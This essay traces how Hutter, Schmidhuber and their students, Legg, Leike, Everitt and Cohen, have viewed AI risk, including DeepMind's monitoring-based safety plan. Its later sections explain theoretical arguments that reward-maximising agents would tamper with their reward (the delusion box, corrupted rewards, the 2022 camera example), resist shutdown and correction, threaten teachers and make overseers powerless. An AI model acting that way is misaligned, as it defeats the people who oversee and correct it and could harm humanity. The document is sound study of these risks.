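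Hutter later began to treat the loss of control as a research problem. Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that human-level AI would have many benefits but "raises serious safety concerns". Hutter also received $276,000 from the *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI safety. In his project summary, published as *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), he describes the control of a superintelligent agent as "what might be the 21st century's most significant existential risk".

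An applicant for safety funding has a reason to stress the danger, and the phrase is cautious. Still, Hutter openly states in the summary what his own theory lacks. AIXI does not model itself reliably or explore safely, the theory covers only a single agent, and researchers don't understand well how to specify goals that match human values.

Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) end their textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by asking whether superintelligent agents are possible, whether people will inevitably build them and what might follow. A forum post, *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, summarizes a keynote Hutter gave around the same time. In the keynote, he said his latest book has a chapter on safety and warned that a small error in this field can be catastrophic. He described agents designed to have no reason to seek power, and others that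 would prefer to shut down once they became superhuman. He added that such systems might one day be conscious, in which case people might want to keep them safe for the systems' own sake, whereas in 2012 he had expected people to treat software minds as disposable.

Hutter has nonetheless stayed in the field. The University of Adelaide's *AIML Special Presentation* (2025), a notice for a talk in November 2025, describes him as a senior researcher at DeepMind and credits his books with "the first sound and complete theory of super-intelligent machines". He has also worked with Legg and other DeepMind colleagues on how AI might develop beyond the human level, with universal AI as the theoretical endpoint.

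Hutter now speaks of existential risk, which implies a judgment that the outcome would be bad. This is an important change from 2012, when he declined to make any such judgment. But he has not answered his own argument from competition. He had predicted that among many agents, those that seek resources would win, whatever their makers intended. The designs in his keynote change what a single agent has reason to do, but an agent that avoids power or shuts itself down would be among the first to lose that competition.

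## What have their students said about the danger?

Legg raised the danger in his 2008 doctoral thesis, four years before Hutter published a paper on the singularity in which he did not judge the outcome. The best evidence of how far Legg differed from Schmidhuber is their 2011 answers to questions about AI risk from the same interviewer.

### Two answers to Alexander Kruel

The interviewer was Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the people who answered him between 2011 and 2013, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the computer scientist Michael Littman. Kruel told them that he was not a journalist and wanted to learn how academics saw the risks. He published Schmidhuber's answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) and added that most of the experts he had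 written to had not replied.

| Topic | Schmidhuber | Legg |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction through badly made AI | "Low for the next few months" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI |
| A rise from human level to far beyond it within hours or days | Probability "high for the next few decades" | Could be very fast or could be impossible |
| Solving friendliness before general intelligence | Attempts to ensure that all AIs are friendly "seem doomed" | Some theory is useful now, but nobody yet understands what has to be made safe |
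| Awareness of the risks | Some researchers are interested, most think it irrelevant for now | Too low, though alarm could start an arms race |
| Comparison with other threats to humanity | AI is less predictable | AI is the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen |

Kruel asked Schmidhuber and Legg the same question about friendliness and nearly the same one about awareness, but his questions about extinction differed. He asked Schmidhuber how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe us out. He asked Legg how likely extinction was if somebody made AI badly, so Legg did not have to consider how likely that mistake was. If the chance of the mistake is one in two, Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent becomes 2.5 to 25 per cent. Legg also limited his figures to the first year or so after human-level AI. He thought humans would probably go extinct over a much longer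 period, and that technology would probably play a part.

Schmidhuber didn't really answer the question about extinction. He said in 2011 that the risk was low for the next few months, but someone certain that AI would kill everyone in 2050 could have said the same. Legg at least gave numbers, but the upper one is ten times the lower, and he added that nobody had a good estimate. The two answers therefore show a difference in seriousness more clearly than a difference in estimated probability.

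Legg worried more than Schmidhuber about the danger, though he was less confident that a rapid intelligence explosion would happen. Schmidhuber thought an explosion lasting only hours or days was likely in the coming decades because some of his group's work, including the Gödel machine, was "almost there". Legg expected the people who understood the first human-level system to scale it up themselves, and thought the machine would probably begin to improve itself only afterwards. He did not know how fast this would go, because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from additional computing power.

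One of Kruel's readers noticed that Schmidhuber's answer is hard to reconcile with his belief that no single AI will dominate the others. If a machine can go from human level to vastly superhuman in two days, a rival project a month behind will face a superintelligence before it has a human-level machine of its own. Another reader replied that the world is large and that a machine without robots could run into many practical obstacles. Such obstacles may slow the leader down, but that isn't enough to support Schmidhuber's position. His argument that nobody can guarantee friendly AI assumes that many machines with different goals will compete, and the faster the explosion, the harder it is for the others to catch up.

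Neither Schmidhuber nor Legg accepted the proposal in the question about friendliness. Schmidhuber quoted his argument that nobody can guarantee friendly AI once a practical recipe is public. A reader agreed but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that the recipe should not be published. Legg called the problem a "chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. In his view, safety research becomes more useful as AI advances, whereas nothing in Schmidhuber's argument suggests that more research would help.

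Kruel also asked about funding, which Legg thought the field needed much more of. But he thought the main obstacle was cultural, because few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He feared that once they did, companies and governments might secretly panic and start racing each other.

### From the thesis to the Halloween scenario

Legg is milder in the last chapter of his thesis than in his answers to Kruel. He argues only that people can't rule out superintelligent machines, and that even a small chance of them justifies preparing. He bases much of this argument on hardware. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. The wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner than the brain's nerve fibres and carried signals about 4 million times faster. Legg put the brain's computing power at roughly 10¹⁶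 operations per second, ten times that of the fastest machine in 2008. If that estimate was a hundred times too low, he expected the necessary machine to arrive about ten years later.

Legg then quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and drew a moral conclusion from his own definition of intelligence. He reasoned that a superintelligent machine could by definition achieve a vast range of goals, so it would have nearly absolute power. Since "power amplifies intention", it could bring great prosperity or a nightmare. He observed that ethical debate usually starts only after a technology arrives, and that societies had argued for centuries over principles as plain as racial equality. He did not argue that a machine would turn against people for reasons of its own. He hoped that his introduction to AIXI would encourage others to use the theory to study safety, as Hutter's later students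 did.

The chapter also praised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, then the best-known organisation working on "Friendly AI". After the thesis, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, according to The Lecture List (2009). It also announced his next public statement on the subject, a talk at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009.

Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, summarised the talk, which lasted about two hours and ended on a slide that Legg called the Halloween Scenario. It started from three assumptions about the early 2020s:

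- Desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Many groups would then build brain-like systems, and the most promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the desktops. A nearly human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when it ran on such a machine, and there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

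Legg was right about the competition between research groups and their demand for computing power, but wrong about how the most capable systems would be built. Companies built them by training language models on enormous amounts of text, not by copying the brain's reward system. Nor has any program become superintelligent overnight by moving to a larger computer. His last point has held up better, because researchers still have no agreed theory for guaranteeing that a superintelligent machine is safe.

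Wood considered two responses. Moving researchers from general AI to Friendly AI seemed very hard to him, because the work went on independently in many countries. He thought it reckless just to hope that general AI would take longer than Legg expected. A commenter on his post doubted that Friendly AI was possible before researchers understood general AI, which is close to what Legg told Kruel two years later.

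### When did they expect it?

Perhaps Legg worried more because he expected human-level AI sooner. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028 and was 90 per cent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 Legg repeated the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. The mean is later than the mode, which is the most likely date, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

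These two numbers determine the whole curve. Counting from the end of 2011, the mode is about 13 years away and the mean about 16, so

$$e^{\mu-\sigma^2} = 13 \qquad\qquad e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} = 16$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time. Solving the equations gives a σ of about 0.37 and a median waiting time of about 15 years. In 2011, Legg's curve therefore implied an even chance that human-level AI would arrive by about the end of 2026, and a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2020 and 2039.

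In his answers to Kruel that year, Legg gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. The curve reaches 90 per cent around 2036, so Legg was less confident about the later part of his forecast than the curve implies.

Two of his nearer predictions came a little late. Al Fin reported that he expected computers performing 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022. In 2011 he also expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in 2022, used one network to play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, but it could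 not hear.

JD Supra reported that Legg, in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reaffirmed his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. He had been making much the same forecast for well over a decade. He later distinguished several stages of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people can typically do, and "full AGI" can also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

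In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He rejected claims by executives at OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI had defined AGI as a system able to do most economically valuable mental work. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) ("DeepMind co-founder warns: AI capability must not run ahead of safety") reports that Legg doubted whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, met even that definition.

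Legg has kept the same date for fifteen years, but his forecast has in effect changed. His 2011 curve put about half of its probability before the autumn of 2026. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving by the end of 2028 is only about 30 per cent on the same curve. Legg still puts the chance at 50 per cent, so he has in effect become more confident that the remaining steps will be quick, unless minimal AGI is an easier target than the human-level AI he first had in mind.

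Schmidhuber never published a distribution like Legg's. He told Kruel that his field might "soon" produce general problem solvers that ran on computers with roughly the power of a human brain. He puts his Omega point around 2040, later than most of Legg's distribution, but expects the great changes to come ever faster before then. This gap of about a decade can't explain why Legg calls AI the greatest risk of the century while Schmidhuber tells people to be delighted.

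Legg and Schmidhuber also both forecast dates within their lifetimes. A reader of Schmidhuber's interview suspected that people who work on general AI tend to overestimate the chance that it will arrive in the next few decades, because they assume that if their own approach fails, nobody else's will succeed. Another reader saw no strong sign of this in either man. If the bias exists, it would make both dates too early and would not distinguish the two men.

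### Building the thing he warned about

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and the company aimed from the start to build general AI. When he named AI as the greatest risk of the century, he had been trying to create it for about a year. His chicken-and-egg argument is a partial defence, since people can study a system's safety better once they know what kind of system it will be. But as one reader of his interview objected, researchers can check whether a design is safe before they build it.

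NZEDGE's 2017 profile *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes Legg as hiring staff, setting the direction of DeepMind, which had about 400 people, and leading its safety work. That work included a "big red button" for stopping a machine that behaved in ways people did not want.

The fullest account of DeepMind's approach during his time there is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. Legg is one of its senior authors and Everitt one of the main contributors. The paper addresses risks of significant harm to humanity. It starts from assumptions that the founders of universal AI theory would recognise. Shah, Irpan and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human level. They consider it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, and that automated research will then produce more and better AI researchers in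 a runaway loop. Solomonoff described the same loop in 1985.

Because powerful systems may arrive so soon, Legg and his co-authors concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to existing training methods. They acknowledge that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that these will be ready in time. The Gödel machine, by contrast, changes nothing without a proof. Legg and his co-authors also think AI may have to do more of the safety work itself, because the runaway loop would leave people very little time to notice and react to new problems.

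Their plan has two lines of defence against misalignment, which they define as an AI knowingly causing harm that its developers did not intend:

- Developers try to train a system that has the right goals. Because people can't reliably judge the work of a machine more capable than themselves, other AI systems help them to evaluate it.
- Developers also prepare for the possibility that the training has failed. They treat the AI as a company treats an employee who might be a spy, by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can reach.

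The plan relies on AI improving without sudden large jumps, so that developers can test each stage before the next. If companies went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, the authors think a serious unforeseen problem would be very likely. The plan addresses systems that match or exceed the top 1 per cent of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work.

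DeepMind's plan also leaves out structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, companies and AI systems, and which nobody could prevent by fixing any one system. Schmidhuber and Hutter are both pessimistic about control because of this kind of risk. They expect competition among many AIs to favour those that seek resources, and DeepMind's plan would not address that worry even if it worked perfectly. The paper argues, reasonably, that a single developer can do little about structural risks and that they often require new norms or institutions, but to Schmidhuber the whole effort seems doomed for that reason.

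### Jan Leike

Leike has worked on alignment for most of his career. After his thesis he joined DeepMind. There he and Legg worked with OpenAI researchers on a way to give an AI system goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and choose the better one, and the system learns a reward from many such choices. The research started from a question that Hutter's formula leaves open, which is what AIXI should be rewarded for. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. In 2018 Leike, Everitt, Legg and three colleagues proposed extending the method to tasks too difficult for people to judge alone, with AI systems helping them.

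Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, began leading a team that was supposed to work out within four years how to align AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The same year, Leike put the probability of a catastrophe from AI at between 10 and 90 per cent. With a range that wide, he claimed little more than that the risk is serious and not yet settled.

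Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote in public posts that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, a rival company, to continue the same research. He therefore objected to how OpenAI was building advanced AI, but not to safety researchers working at companies that build it.

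His later writing is more hopeful. In January 2025 he argued that developers should align AI systems rather than rely on controlling ones that might be misaligned. A year later he published a post titled *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. Part of his evidence was that newer models had been doing better in automated audits, in which one AI system puts another into many situations and looks for bad behaviour.

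This is real evidence about the models the auditors examined. But as Legg and his colleagues at DeepMind had already pointed out, supervision becomes harder as the gap between a system and its supervisor grows, and an audit finds only misbehaviour that the auditor can recognise. Leike also works for a company that sells these models, though he had given up a leading position at OpenAI over safety, so he does not always say what suits his employer.

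### Everitt and Cohen

Everitt followed a path similar to Leike's, going to DeepMind after his doctorate to work on safety. In 2018 he surveyed the field with Hutter and the legal scholar Gary Lea, covering technical problems, proposed designs and public policy. Everitt's public statements are less dramatic than Leike's and mostly take the form of research papers.

Cohen is the most outspoken of the group. In 2022 he, his teacher Hutter and the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with the source of its reward, with catastrophic results. In January 2023 Cohen told a committee of the British parliament that superhuman AI might kill everyone. He has also called for governments to regulate the most dangerous kinds of agent before anyone builds them.

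### The students who worked on other things

Legg, Leike, Everitt and Cohen are well known partly because they talk about danger, so they are a poor sample of Schmidhuber and Hutter's students. Others became prominent without making safety their subject.

| Person | Tie to the teachers | Main later work | Public statements on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepp Hochreiter | Diploma thesis under Schmidhuber, 1991 | LSTM; professor in Linz | Not known for one |
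| Alex Graves | Doctorate under Schmidhuber | Speech and handwriting recognition, networks with external memory; DeepMind | Not known for one |
| Daan Wierstra | Doctorate under Schmidhuber | Game-playing and generative networks; DeepMind | Not known for one |
| Shane Legg | Doctorate under Hutter, with Schmidhuber as co-advisor | Co-founder of DeepMind; general AI and safety | 2008, 2009, 2011, 2023, 2025, 2026 |
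| Joel Veness | Developed MC-AIXI-CTW with Hutter and others | Game-playing, prediction and compression; DeepMind | Not known for one |
| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate under Hutter | Mathematics of learning by trial and error; DeepMind | Not known for one |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter | Alignment; DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter | Safety; DeepMind | 2018, 2025 |
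| Elliot Catt | Doctorate under Hutter and Veness | Universal AI theory; DeepMind | Co-author of the 2024 textbook, which has a chapter on safety |
| Michael Cohen | Co-author of Hutter | Safety and regulation | 2022, 2023 |

Four of the ten people in the table made safety a large part of their work. One of them, Cohen, is on the list only because he wrote papers with Hutter, and without him the figure is three of nine. The share would probably be lower still in a complete list of former students, because people who speak about extinction attract more attention than people who prove theorems about learning. The table shows what these people worked on more reliably than what they think, since a researcher may worry about AI without ever writing about it.

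The four also came to AI safety through Hutter. Hochreiter, Graves and Wierstra, who trained with Schmidhuber alone, became known for neural networks, while Legg had Schmidhuber only as his second advisor. With such small numbers this might be chance, but it counts against the idea that Schmidhuber's own pupils turned against him. The disagreement is mostly between Schmidhuber and some of Hutter's students, and Hutter has moved closer to those students since 2012.

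Eight of the ten have worked at DeepMind. Those who studied safety were often colleagues of those who made systems more capable, and Legg was responsible for some of both kinds of work. A student's choice of subject therefore doesn't show whether he wanted powerful AI to exist. Apart from Cohen, the people who warned of the danger joined the companies that were trying to build powerful AI.

### Signatures

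In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg signed it, as did Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. This was consistent with what Legg had told Kruel twelve years earlier, that AI and an engineered pathogen were the two greatest risks of the century. Signing also committed him to little, because the statement did not ask anyone to stop or delay anything. Schmidhuber took the opposite view that year in his interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, where he compared AI favourably with the hydrogen bomb. Hutter's own words about existential risk in his grant summary are better evidence of his views than any joint letter.

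The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The AI researchers whose signatures made news were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, not Legg or Leike. The ban would have stopped Legg's and Leike's employers from pursuing their most ambitious plans.

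In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a proposal between these two, calling for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models without pausing research altogether. According to CNA, Legg told the Financial Times that the idea was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and that capabilities must not get ahead of safety controls. 凤凰网科技 reports that he also wanted serious discussion of how to carry it out.

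He made these remarks as DeepMind opened an institute on the effects of AGI, which he leads with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google. In one of its first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, both co-authors of the 2025 safety paper, criticised OpenAI for a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. They suggested that regulation might help, because competition weakens a company's incentive to keep its models transparent. They still thought the industry could keep building more capable models, provided developers designed them to be transparent from the start.

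## Does the theory itself predict that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous?

Some of these warnings rest on mathematics as well as judgment. AIXI has an exact definition, so researchers can work out how it would behave. Hutter suggested in 2012 that competition would push software minds towards becoming AIXIs limited only by their computing power, and that studying AIXI would therefore be a way to study them. He listed questions about AIXI's behavior and gave provisional answers to some.

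| Would AIXI do this? | Hutter's answer in 2012 | His reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to and trust a teacher | Likely yes | None given |
| Take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system | Likely no | It would die and lose its future reward |
| Copy itself or have descendants | Likely yes | If it believed they would serve its goals |
| Commit suicide | Depends on its upbringing | Yes if it expected heaven, no if it expected hell |
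| Improve itself (for agents weaker than AIXI) | Likely yes | Improvement brings more reward |
| Manipulate or threaten teachers for reward | Likely yes | None given |

He left open whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths or killers, or would be friendly because helping others also helped them.

Hutter's answers about drugs and about teachers are hard to reconcile. An agent that threatens its teacher to get a higher reward is already engaged in reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. If it will do that to a teacher, it has no obvious reason to spare its own sensors, and the only reason Hutter gave was that drugs kill.

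### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring of IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute, and Laurent Orseau, who worked in Paris, gave an agent modelled on AIXI a "delusion box". The box acts like a drug that doesn't kill, and it sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At first it passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to deliver any observation and any reward. It represents every shortcut of this kind, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers the reward.

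Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), because Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

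$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will switch once it is 67 per cent sure of the box, and one that earns 0.8 will switch once it is 83 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau considered three other kinds of agent. One that seeks a goal defined by its observations will fake the observations, and one that is rewarded for correct predictions will feed itself a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the delusion box, since it learns nothing from data it wrote itself. They add in a footnote that a Gödel machine's demand for proof would not prevent self-deception. A reward maximiser that deceives itself really does get more reward, so the theorem the machine must prove is true.

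Their agent also differs from a human drug user because it can change the reward without altering its other observations, so it still sees and reasons as well as before. Hutter's reason for answering "likely no" doesn't cover this case. He cited the paper next to his list, so he may have been thinking only of hacks that shorten the agent's life.

A deluded agent could be useless without being dangerous. The danger arises when Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the agent either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. While its code is intact, the delusion box gives it the maximum reward. Maximizing reward is then the same task as surviving, and anyone who might repair the agent or switch it off threatens both. They mention that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by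 hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

They present all this as "statements" with "arguments", not theorems, and they show the equivalence with survival only for an agent that already knows its environment. They recommend the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best basis for general AI because it behaves as designed. That recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because such an agent seeks information, like the curious machines that Schmidhuber expects to protect life, and it might take apart whatever contains some.

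*Delusion Box*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with arguing before the paper appeared that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the agent's goal on the state of the world according to its model, rather than on the signals it receives, so that it gains nothing by faking them. One objection is that this requires an accurate model. Hibbard replied that an inaccurate model has simpler dangers, since an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. His reply is fair for gross errors, but a model can be accurate enough to keep an agent alive and still be wrong about what its designers wanted.

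### Would an agent rewrite its own goal?

Another shortcut for an agent that can edit its own code is to adopt an easier goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016, with Hutter as senior author) gives the example of a general agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

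Their answer depends on how the agent values the future. In their model, each time the agent acts, it also chooses the utility function (or the rule of behaviour) it will have at the next step, and it can make any change it likes. For example, playing chess seriously might be worth 0.6 per step by the agent's present utility function, while an agent that had stopped caring about chess would score 0.1 by that same function.

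- An agent that judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time expects 1 per step after the change, so it types the command.
- An agent that doesn't anticipate how the change will affect its behaviour sees no difference between typing the command and leaving it alone, and may change itself by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effect and judges it by its present utility function compares 0.6 with 0.1 and keeps its goal.

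Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the last kind of agent. Hibbard had already proved that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that essentially all its optimal policies do, which is a stronger guarantee because it largely rules out the agent following an optimal policy that changes its goal. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, provided it behaves in much the same way, which is consistent with Hutter's guess that agents would improve themselves.

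The result holds only under conditions that ordinary learning programs often don't meet. In their 2018 survey, Everitt and colleagues point out that model-free agents, which learn which actions bring reward without modelling the world, don't evaluate future scenarios by their present goal. Q-learning, a standard method, ignores how a change to the agent would alter its later behaviour. And if the agent learns its goal as it goes along, the goal itself may favour a change.

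"Harmless" here also means only that the agent keeps its goal. If that goal is to maximise a reward signal, the agent won't edit the goal, but it will still gain by tampering with the signal. The agent would also keep a bad goal, as a Gödel machine would. The 2018 survey warns that agents may resist shutdown and correction by their designers.

### When the reward is wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, examine whether an agent could learn the right goal from faulty rewards. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing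 in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

The first result is that without some assumption about the errors, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings may be right or exactly reversed, and the robot cannot tell which from what it observes. If it spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower, it gets a true reward of 70 in one case and 30 in the other, while a robot that knew the truth would get 100 in either. However it divides its time, it loses at least 50 compared with that robot in the worse case, out of a possible 100. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

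They then make the problem easier by assuming that some situations, such as being back in the laboratory, are certainly free of error, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They also assume that high rewards are common, and that the agent can't fall into traps and can stay wherever it likes. Even so, an agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt, and does its best to allow for this, can still do almost as badly as possible.

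Two remedies help under further assumptions. One is evidence that doesn't all come through the faulty channel. If the robot can learn about the shower while it is somewhere else, from a supervisor's judgment or from stories about how people behave, the short circuit no longer affects all its evidence about showers. The other is quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among the options that look good enough instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose 1,000 situations show a reward of at least 0.9, and 10 of them are corrupt and show 1. An agent that picks the highest reading may well end up in one of the 10, while one that picks at random from the 1,000 avoids them 99 times in 100. The random choice gives up some reward, and its advantage disappears if most of the high readings are false.

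The argument in the 2017 paper does not depend on the agent being superintelligent, since the boat was a very simple program, and it does not conclude that an agent would seize power. The paper gives good reason to expect that capable agents will often have the wrong goal, but it does not address what they would do to people in pursuing it.

### The argument of 2022

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent which learns its goal from messages can't distinguish the message from what the message is about. In the paper's example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the distant hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, and the near hypothesis, that the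 reward is whatever number the camera sees. The designers intend the distant one. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

The argument uses six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a human does, so it will think of the near hypothesis.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on the result.
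3. It has no strong built-in bias against the near hypothesis.
4. A test between the hypotheses is possible, and costs little whichever of them is true.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an agent with many possible actions could not achieve something, it probably can. Some way of taking lasting control of the reward therefore probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win, including a struggle with people who want to stop it.

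The first four give the agent a reason to tamper with its reward, and the other two give it the means.

A small calculation shows how little suspicion the agent needs. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.8 per step by honest work, and gives the near hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. Covering the camera's view for one step is reversible. It pays 1 if the near hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, so the agent expects 0.1 instead of its usual 0.8, and the test costs 0.7. If the near hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent can earn an extra 0.2 in each of the remaining 999 steps. The expected benefit is

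$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 999 \approx 20$$

The test is clearly worth making, although covering the camera for good without one would have an expected value of only 100, against 800 for honest work. In the same position, Ring and Orseau's formula guarantees that the agent will cheat only once it is 83 per cent sure. When the agent can run a test that sacrifices little reward, a probability of 0.4 per cent is enough to make it try. Anyone who knows how the machine works would have little doubt about the result, because the reward does arrive through the camera.

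Once the agent controls its reward, the reward can fall only if the agent loses that control. If there were one chance in a thousand at each step that somebody would take that control away, the agent would probably lose it before the end, so it has good reason to prevent this. More defences and energy reserves always make its position slightly safer, and its calculation gives no weight to the people who need the same energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Hutter and his co-authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Hutter had guessed in 2012 that AIXI would threaten its teachers, but the later argument implies that it would do better to make them powerless.

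### Which assumptions do critics reject?

The most disputed step is the one from thinking of the near hypothesis to acting on it. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope accept that an advanced agent could think of it, but in their view reward shapes an agent during training and is not necessarily what the agent pursues afterwards. One critic compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

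Cohen replies that an agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, can do well only if it treats reward as evidence of what counts as success and then pursues whatever produces it. A critic answered that the agent might do so because it liked winning, without caring about reward for its own sake. Cohen thinks the deeper motive makes no difference, just as we could predict what would happen to a wanted man who walked into the White House even if we didn't know why he went.

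Cohen's argument holds for an agent that gets nearly as much reward as possible in every environment, but he has not shown that training produces such an agent. A system might pursue points in every game it plays without ever trying to control the memory cell that records its reward. People are a possible example, since few of us organise our lives around stimulating the brain's reward system. Cohen answers that we are poor evidence about machines that learn only from reward, because evolution gave us instincts that we didn't learn from reward. But most current AI systems don't learn only from reward either.

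Even if the critics are right, they still have reason to worry. Pope has remarked that an AI might want to control its reward button anyway, to stop its trainers from changing its values.

Cohen concedes that the assumption about bias is weaker for some agents than for others. A program that has only seen chess boards can describe its world most simply as a chess board, and would need a far longer description to include the computer on which the game runs. Cohen expects this bias to vanish in agents that work in the real world, because they need to model computers and people anyway. That is plausible, but Leike's results on AIXI imply that the weight an agent gives to the near hypothesis also depends on the choice of universal computer.

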